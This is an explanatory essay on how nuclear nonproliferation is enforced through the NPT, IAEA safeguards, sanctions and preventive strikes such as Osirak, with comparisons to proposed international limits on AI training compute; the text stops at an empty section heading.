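# Preventive strikes, sabotage, sanctions and inspections in nuclear nonproliferation, and what they imply for limits on AI training

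## Nuclear limits, compute limits and the means of enforcing them

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. It relies on a 1968 treaty, inspectors who check that states comply, and penalties, from trade restrictions to bombing, for states that other governments believe are violating the treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have the capability by the 1970s, according to Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, in the magazine Asterisk.

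People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have taken this history as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Their proposals include an inspectorate for AI, controls on the supply of AI chips, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Some proposals would cap the amount of computation used to train an AI model and back inspections of training with sanctions, sabotage or military force. The case for these proposals depends partly on how such measures worked against nuclear programmes and how they affected the inspectors.

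### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Its atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split other atoms. Getting enough of this material is the most significant technical hurdle to building a weapon, according to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is almost identical chemically and barely heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and almost every plant now does this by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched up to about 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) puts the threshold for "highly enriched" at 20% and adds that any highly enriched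 uranium could be used in a weapon, given enough material and skill.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 5%. A tonne of natural uranium holds about 7 kg of uranium-235 and 993 kg of uranium-238. At 5% enrichment, the same 7 kg is mixed with only 133 kg of uranium-238, so the plant has already removed 860 kg of the roughly 992 kg it must remove to reach 90%. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, and effort is not exactly proportional to the weight removed, but the pattern is the same.) This is why a stock of reactor fuel worries inspectors, and a stock at 60% worries them far more. It is also why breakout time matters. This is the time a state would need, after deciding to break a limit, to obtain what the limit was meant to deny it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* says that a state with a working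 enrichment plant can often produce enough uranium for one weapon in just months. Building the weapon takes further technology.

The other route uses plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature but forms in a reactor's uranium fuel as the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that operators must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

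Both routes need plants that few states have. The 2025 tables of significant facilities from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, list eleven states with an enrichment plant in operation and eight with a reprocessing plant. Enrichment plants vary enormously in size. Russia's plant at Novouralsk has a capacity of 13.3 million separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort), while North Korea's at Yongbyon has perhaps 8,000 to 16,000, about a thousandth as much. A weapons programme can manage with a plant far smaller than a power industry needs, and a state might hope to keep such a plant undeclared, meaning unreported to inspectors.

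The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which one bomb could be made, either 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks of June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

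The technology used to make bomb material also has civilian uses. SIPRI lists France's large reprocessing plant at La Hague as civilian, along with most of the world's enrichment capacity, and a commercial enrichment plant can be reconfigured to make bomb material. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) therefore goes too far when it describes "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear use and classes reprocessing among the steps with no peaceful purpose. The operator's intention is often what distinguishes a fuel programme from a weapons programme, and the 1968 treaty had to deal with that.

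### The treaty bargain, and who enforces it

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven short articles. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and visits the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

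In exchange, these states keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it. The nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. No party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with fissile material, or with the special equipment for making it, unless safeguards apply to the material. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

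The treaty contains no penalty for cheating, and its preamble recalls the UN Charter's rule against the threat or use of force. Penalties come from elsewhere, and the inspectors themselves have little power to impose them. Under the IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the 35-nation Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to put matters right and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for supplied materials and equipment back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights, but it has no further powers of its own.

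The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. But any of its five permanent members can veto either step, and these are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Individual governments can also act alone, through sanctions, sabotage or air strikes, whether or not the law allows it.

Few cases reach the Security Council. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year. Iran's latest case shows how loosely the Board's findings can be connected to enforcement by the Council. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the UK government (2025), the resolution named the Council as the organ competent to deal with the questions it raised. Israel began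 bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The Board did not formally report Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, about fifteen months after the bombing began, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China cast two of the three votes against, and Murphy judged concrete action by the Council unlikely because both hold a veto.

A government deciding whether to admit inspectors must also judge what the states that read the inspectors' reports will do next, and the IAEA cannot make promises on those states' behalf.

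Enforcement explains only part of the nonproliferation record. Robichaud thinks that the threat of sanctions and force is part of why the rules worked, but he also gives weight to security guarantees, which reduced allies' need for a bomb of their own, and suggests that a general norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than either. Most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against the bomb. The famous enforcement cases therefore involve the few unusual states for which guarantees and norms had not been enough.

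### Training runs and compute limits

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers step by step until the model performs its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs, the largest of their time, have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run on its list of known runs is xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5×10²⁶ FLOP. There may well be larger ones, and developers often treat the exact figure as proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

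Numbers of this size explain the need for specialised chips in bulk. The size of a run, C, is the number of chips N, times the operations each chip sustains per second r, times the duration in seconds t:

C = N × r × t

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. If it sustains 40% of that, a single chip would need about 40,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A developer would need about 145,000 chips to finish in 100 days, or about 29,000 to finish in 500. The same arithmetic gives a rough equivalent of breakout time, because a state with more chips could complete a forbidden run sooner. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

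Hardware in such quantities is scarce and unevenly spread. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. The gap between those two countries is also wide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate by Ben Cottier that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

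A compute limit is a rule that forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP or requires them to be supervised, usually with controls on the chips that could perform them. No international compute limit is in force as of December 2026. Proposals differ on the threshold, which determines how many developers the rule would affect. The first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A flat ban at that level would stop developers from starting new runs above the threshold, but they could still use their existing models and train any number of smaller ones.

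Such a ban would not restrict most of a laboratory's computing. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Some of that work could make a model later trained below the limit more capable, so a rule that counts only the FLOP of single runs would control less than it might seem to.

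### From export bans to air strikes

Governments have used five kinds of measure against nuclear programmes, and proposals for AI borrow from all of them.

Supply controls apply before any state is accused of a violation. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting states agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. The AI counterpart is export controls on advanced chips, which the United States already has. Klyman and Piliero cite Nvidia's repeated workarounds as a sign of how hard firms will look for loopholes. Sanctions cut a state off from trade or finance until it changes its behaviour. The UN has authorised them against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud calls their record in hard cases mixed, though he thinks the prospect of sanctions has deterred other states.

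Covert sabotage damages a programme without an open attack, and often no one admits responsibility. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Threats of force range from the American phrase "all options are on the table" to an ultimatum with a deadline. Actual force includes Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and early 2026. Such strikes are usually preventive, meaning that they target a danger that might arise later rather than an imminent attack.

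The same measure can be used for deterrence or compellence. Deterrence means trying to prevent an act that has not begun, for example by threatening to bomb a secret enrichment plant if a state builds one. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means trying to make a state stop what it is doing or do something new, such as dismantling a plant or opening a site to inspectors by a set date.

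Compellence is generally harder than deterrence because the government has to give way in public, often by a deadline and after spending years and a great deal of money on the programme. It also has reason to fear that one concession will invite the next demand. A deterred government need only carry on as before, and can always say that it never meant to do the forbidden thing. Both deterrence and compellence depend on assurance, the believable promise that a state which complies will not be punished or attacked anyway, because without it the state gains nothing by complying.

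Whether enforcing a limit requires deterrence or compellence depends on whether the parties are already doing what it prohibits. Under the 1968 nuclear treaty, most members agreed not to start building nuclear weapons. With a compute limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, several companies, and the governments behind them, would have to stop training runs they already do. For them, enforcement would begin as compellence, though it might later become deterrence.

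Inspection complicates both. Suppose a government expects punishment with probability q if it keeps inspectors out and with probability a if it lets them in. Call the harm of the punishment P, and the cost of inspection itself, in lost secrets and lost freedom of action, c. Admitting the inspectors is the better choice when

(q − a) × P > c

A harsher punishment favours inspection only if q is larger than a. If leaders expect to be bombed whatever they do, q equals a, and no increase in P will persuade them to admit inspectors. If they think that inspectors' reports will supply the grounds for an attack or help an attacker plan it, a may be larger than q, in which case each increase in P gives them more reason to keep inspectors out.

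Real governments do not know these probabilities, and pride and domestic politics also affect their decisions. But both readings have defenders in the case of Iran, which by September 2026 had still not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Some argue that Iran accepted intrusive inspection only because of pressure, others that pressure eventually led Iran to deny inspectors access. It is similarly unclear whether the threat of punishment would make a state more or less willing to admit inspectors under a compute limit backed by force.

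## What inspectors can and cannot establish

An inspector in a nuclear store can count the containers, weigh them and measure their contents. These checks can test whether the state has described the store accurately, but not whether it left another building off its list. Inspectors therefore distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state says it is, in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material or activity that it should have declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the same two tests in a framework for checking rules on large-scale AI development.

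Inspectors can check that a state's declaration is correct by going through the items it lists, but to establish that it is complete, they would have to rule out undeclared nuclear material and activities anywhere in the country. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, and the agency aims for "credible" assurance instead.

The IAEA's legal authority has covered both declared and undeclared nuclear material from the start. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for most safeguards agreements, applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. It also limits the agency, which may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must avoid undue interference in the running of plants, and must obtain the state's consent to each inspector it appoints.

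### How much, and how soon

Under the 1972 text, the objective of safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of ...". Diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. They need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must detect the loss.

The agency uses the significant quantity to answer the first question. For the second, it estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table gives both figures from the glossary, along with the agency's traditional target for the interval between checks.

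| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

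The conversion times are cautious because they assume that the state has already made and tested every other part of the weapon and has a conversion plant ready. Even so, the state might finish shaping plutonium metal before a monthly check revealed that the metal was missing. An advisory group proposed the original numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

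The significant quantity also determines how much work each visit involves. Suppose a store holds N identical containers and a state would have to remove r of them to obtain one significant quantity. If inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, the number of containers they must measure, chosen at random, is roughly

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/r))

If 400 cans each hold 1 kg of plutonium, a state would need to divert eight of them to get 8 kg (r = 8), and inspectors would have to measure about 100 cans for a 90% chance of detection (β = 0.1). If each can held 4 kg, the state would need only two, and inspectors would have to measure about 270 of the 400 for the same chance.

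Because of these intervals, a long absence of inspectors matters even without evidence of cheating. In March 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had not had access to Iran's previously declared enriched uranium for more than eight months, and that verification was "long overdue" by standard practice (IAEA, 2026).

### From declaration to special inspection

Safeguards begin with the state's own accounts. The state measures its nuclear material, reports changes to the agency and describes the design of each facility. It must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, well before nuclear material arrives. Inspectors then check these accounts with their own measurements.

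For each part of a plant they calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The difference between recorded and measured material should be zero in a store of sealed containers. It almost never is in a plant that dissolves and mixes its material, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks inside the pipes. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year might draw up its annual balance with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the loss must be about 3.3 times that error, or roughly 260 kg (33 significant quantities). Few states have a plant that large, and more frequent balances help, but accounting alone cannot guarantee that nobody has taken enough for a bomb.

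Seals and cameras cover part of the gap. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records movements in the room. Together they preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where monitored material is, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

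Other methods can reveal what a state has left out of its declarations. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium whose composition does not fit the declared work. In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can show construction or unusual activity but not what happens inside buildings.

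The agency has no spies, so it also depends on tips from governments and others. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay 2016) recounts how the long dispute over Iran began in 2002 with allegations that the country was building undeclared facilities at Natanz and Arak. Such information is valuable but awkward to use, because a government chooses what to share and when, often has its own quarrel with the accused state, and may refuse to let the agency reveal where the information came from. Inspectors therefore have to find their own evidence before they can report a breach with any authority.

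If routine visits and the state's explanations don't resolve a question, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may extend to places the state has not declared. The Board of Governors can declare the visit "essential and urgent" and call on the state to allow it without delay, but inspectors cannot force entry if the state refuses, as North Korea did in 1993.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards, and inspectors visited its declared sites every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that the annual inspections had missed almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Iraq had been working on electromagnetic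 enrichment, partly at the Tuwaitha research centre, where inspectors regularly checked other buildings.

National intelligence services had also underestimated the programme, which some historians trace to Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor. Hirsch (2004) writes that pre-war estimates put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough fissile material for a bomb, but that the programme proved far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

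Iraq's inspectors had the legal right to safeguard undeclared material, but their routine work consisted of checking declared material at declared places. A little arithmetic shows how misleading a clean record of this kind can be. Suppose observers give a probability p that a state has an undeclared plant, and inspectors would discover such a plant with probability d. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the plant exists becomes

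p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose there is a 10% probability that a country has a hidden plant, and let d be the chance that inspectors would find it if it existed. A clean report lowers the probability to about 1% if d is 90%, and to about 5% if d is 50%. If d is zero, the probability stays at 10% however many clean reports arrive. For Iraq's undeclared sites d was close to zero, so clean reports were almost no evidence that Iraq had declared everything. Nobody can measure d directly, because the plants that inspectors miss do not appear in any statistics.

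### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a review meant to test whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could adopt some of the resulting measures under its existing authority. Others needed new legal consent from each state, so the Board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

A state that accepts the Protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry to the agency, including uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can compare these declarations with satellite images, trade records and each other. They can also visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working.

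This is well short of a right to go anywhere at any time. Inspectors may not check the wider declaration item by item, and at many locations they can request access only to resolve a specific question or inconsistency. The state can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs. At a place the state has never declared, they may collect environmental samples, but if the state cannot provide access, it can offer another way of answering the question. The Board must approve the method before inspectors can sample across a wide area. The Protocol also gives inspectors no power to question unwilling scientists and no general authority to look for weapons research that uses no nuclear material.

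States can decline the Protocol. The IAEA counted 144 states with it in force in June 2025. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, lists 19 countries that regard it as an integral part of safeguards, among them the United States, Japan and Indonesia. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, holds that extra measures must not diminish the rights of countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons. Those countries have a reasonable complaint, because the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only at facilities they choose to offer.

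Only states with the Protocol can receive the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of these also had the Protocol. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137. For 61 it could vouch only for declared material, and it could do no more than that for the 45 states without the Protocol. The number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 in 2025, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service. Findlay writes that even Australia and Canada, which cooperated fully, waited many years for it.

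The agency draws the broader conclusion when it has reviewed everything it knows about a country and found no warning signs. This is much better evidence than a clean inspection of declared sites, but it is still a judgement. The agency draws no conclusion, not even the narrower one, about some small states that have an old form of agreement, which suspends most inspection because they reported little or no nuclear material.

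### How different violations would look

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international authority over AI training, modeled on the nuclear inspectorate. It credits the inspectorate's layered methods with making violations "detectable in practice", but whether that is true depends on the violation.

Inspectors are best at detecting the sudden removal of declared material. A broken seal or an empty rack is hard to explain, and random measurements should expose any substitute left in its place. Slow removal from a large processing plant is harder to detect because the loss may look like measurement error for a long time. But a series of small apparent losses would arouse suspicion before any single material balance did.

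A state might also use a declared plant for undeclared production, for instance by irradiating extra uranium in a reactor to make plutonium. The accounts would still balance, because the extra uranium was never entered in them. Inspectors would have to find evidence in operating records that did not fit the reactor's output, in camera footage, or in particles from a sample.

Inspectors have no material accounts to check and no camera footage to review at an undeclared plant supplied with undeclared material. A routine inspection would find the country's records in order, as in Iraq. Discovering such a plant takes a satellite image, a suspicious purchase, a stray particle of nuclear material or an informant. Weapons design may leave even less evidence. Inspectors spent years asking about a chamber for explosives tests that Iran had allegedly installed at its Parchin military base. According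 to Findlay, the agency still could not carry out the verification it needed there when it issued its final assessment in December 2015.

Inspectors can tell when a state openly shuts them out, but they cannot then tell whether it is doing anything else wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been in this position over Iran's highly enriched uranium since the attacks on the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, it had still not verified the uranium (IAEA, 2026).

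Of the two cases that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites as successes, inspectors found the problem themselves only in North Korea, where their measurements in the early 1990s contradicted the plutonium declaration. In Iran, they followed up existing allegations about undeclared enrichment facilities, although the paper credits the agency with "uncovering" them. Following up was still useful, because inspectors can establish in public, and in technical detail, what an intelligence service can only assert. But they are much better at investigating a suspicion than at generating one, and we can't tell from the violations they caught how many they missed.

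### From a finding to the Security Council

On paper, the agency's Statute makes the route from inspectors to the Security Council almost automatic, because it says that each report "shall" go on to the next stage. The safeguards agreements leave more discretion. Under the 1972 model, the Board "may" report a state if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so it can act without proof of diversion. But the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and the agreement sets no time limit for this.

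Member states have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance, according to Findlay. The agency's glossary defines it as any violation of a safeguards agreement, which does not distinguish a bookkeeping error from a secret plant. Someone has to make that distinction, and politics influences the words they choose. In 2003 the Bush administration pressed the agency to use the term "non-compliance" about Iran to trigger a referral to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid a referral. The agency's lawyers advised Director General Mohamed ElBaradei that he had discretion, and that "breach" meant the same thing as "non-compliance". He reported "breaches", and the Board repeated his wording, finding non-compliance only in a later resolution.

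The Board's members are governments, with allies and grudges. They prefer consensus and tend to ask for another report unless the evidence is overwhelming. Findlay counts eight cases that led to special reports from 1991 to 2015, and concludes that support for findings of non-compliance fell over time. He attributes this partly to the split between Western and non-aligned members, but adds that the cases grew more technical and the data more ambiguous. A government may therefore abstain because it sincerely doubts the evidence.

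The Board's referrals to the Council have also differed in purpose. It reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action. In December 2015, after Iran had agreed a nuclear deal with six powers, the Board closed its consideration of Iran's alleged past weapons work, although Iran had not fully cooperated with the investigation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) returned to the subject. It assessed that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that Iran had still not credibly explained the material there.

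This discretion lets the Board treat a careless state differently from a deceitful one and gives negotiators time. But it means that an inspected government cannot predict from the evidence alone what will happen to it, and can dismiss an unwelcome finding as political. Iran did so when the Board reported it to the Council in September 2026. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei denied any non-compliance and complained that the resolution ignored the attacks on the sites that inspectors wanted to enter, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*.

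Murphy notes that this was the Board's first such report on Iran in 20 years. By 17 September, eight days later, Russia and China had vetoed the mandate of a UN panel of experts on Iran, according to a British statement carried by Newsroom America.

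## Preventive strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

A government that expects no action from the Security Council can still bomb a rival's reactor, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria long before it attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981 and a reactor in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor on 6 September 2007. Advocates of striking nuclear programmes often cite both raids because neither reactor had started up and neither raid led to a war. But ten years after the Osirak raid, Iraq had a much larger weapons programme than before, while Syria, as far as anyone knows, never tried again.

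### Preventive force and the law

Both raids were preventive, since neither Iraq nor Syria was about to attack Israel. A pre-emptive strike hits an opponent that seems about to attack, so the government ordering it has to predict what its enemy will do in the next hours or days, and may have troop movements or intercepted orders to go on. A government that strikes preventively does so mainly because acting later will be harder, and it has to be right about the next several years. It assumes that its rival wants the weapon and can build it, and that nothing short of force would stop the rival in the meantime.

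The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the attack must have begun. Many governments and lawyers accept a slightly wider right to act against an imminent attack. They trace this right to an incident in 1837, when a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

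An unfinished reactor cannot meet that test. Its owner would still have to finish the reactor, run it, separate the plutonium and build a weapon before it could launch a nuclear attack.

Israel nevertheless defended the Osirak raid as self-defence. Prime Minister Menachem Begin told critics that "another Holocaust would have happened", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). His government also argued that it could not safely wait, because bombing a reactor already in operation might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982, disputed this. In effect, Israel justified the raid on the grounds that its last good chance to prevent an attack was about to pass, rather than that an attack was imminent. This reasoning understandably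 appealed to a government that feared annihilation, but as a general rule it would permit many strikes, since almost any weapons programme is easiest to destroy early.

The policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, describes it as an order that no hostile neighbour may build a reactor that threatens Israel's survival. The doctrine makes no exception for reactors under international inspection.

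On 19 June 1981 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, in which it condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It also held that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that it objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. That left open whether a raid would be acceptable once those means had run out.

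The resolution imposed no sanctions. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, but a proposal to expel the country failed, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Opera*. The United States argued that punishing Israel would greatly harm the agency and the nonproliferation system. Israel therefore faced some diplomatic consequences for a raid that every member of the Council had called illegal, but its government could easily bear them.

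### A reactor that inspectors could see

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared Osirak to the IAEA, but this did not rule out a weapons purpose. Political scientist Dan Reiter traces Iraqi interest in a bomb to 1971 in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor instead. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

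Israel therefore had good reason to suspect Iraq's intentions, but it is unclear whether Osirak could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. The reactor used ordinary water, which absorbs neutrons that could otherwise turn uranium into plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced, and they differ enormously. The last column of the table gives the time needed to accumulate 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, except in the two rows where the source gave the time to one bomb instead.

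| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | Not stated | 10–30 years |
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi planners, 1979 | About 2 kg | 4 years |
| An IAEA official | Not stated | 4 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

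Much of the difference between estimates of the reactor's plutonium output comes from different assumptions about how openly Iraq would have cheated, so the high and low estimates may both be right about the reactor. To make plutonium quickly, Iraq would have had to irradiate a lot of extra uranium. The CIA thought this might raise output to 10 kg a year, but strongly believed that Iraq would have had difficulty doing it without the IAEA or the French noticing. An IAEA official who put the potential at one or two bombs a year likewise assumed that the reactor would use more fuel than normal, which would have alerted the supplier. Iraq would have had some hope of keeping slower production secret.

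The fuel was another possible source of bomb material. Under the original contract, France was to supply uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons grade. It shipped about 12 kg in 1980, containing roughly 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. France had also developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to about 7%, which would run the reactor but could not be used in a bomb. Iraq at first refused it. Six months after the raid, France decided that any rebuilt reactor would get only Caramel. Some experts credit the raid for this decision, but Reiter finds no solid evidence that the raid caused it. François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter nuclear export controls, had become president the month before the bombing.

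### Would Iraq have been caught?

Reiter's case against the raid depends mainly on the technicians and inspectors who would have been in the building. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have watched the reactor pool between visits. By one estimate, diverting enough plutonium for a single weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods weighing up to 20 kg each. Imad Khadduri, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, called the idea of such a diversion "delusional".

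Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, disagreed. He and other critics pointed out that Iraq had already kept inspectors away for several months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site, on the grounds that it was unsafe. A country at war could easily find such reasons again. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed during those months and could still reach the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

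Reiter's best argument is that the fuel supply would have limited how much plutonium Iraq could make, even if inspectors had missed something. Making plutonium would have used more fuel than research, and Iraq could get more only from France. If Iraq had thrown out the foreigners and run the reactor for weapons, it would soon have run short of fuel. According to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected military use.

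What would have happened without the strike therefore depends heavily on France. Reiter thinks that France was serious about preventing an Iraqi bomb, and its refusal to sell the gas-graphite reactor is decent evidence that he is right. But France also wanted to keep a lucrative customer, and Iraq had agreed to accept French technicians only until 1989. Begin's government had asked France and the United States to stop the project, without success, and it would have needed unusual trust in France to let Israel's survival depend on a commercial contract.

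Inspections at Osirak would also have done little to stop nuclear work outside the reactor. Iraq later enriched uranium in secret at Tuwaitha, the research centre that housed Osirak, without inspectors noticing. Even without the raid, Iraq might have turned to secret enrichment once it found Osirak too closely watched. Reiter accepts this but argues that bombing did not solve the problem, since the raid pushed Iraq towards a secret programme anyway, and probably sooner.

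### The programme after the raid

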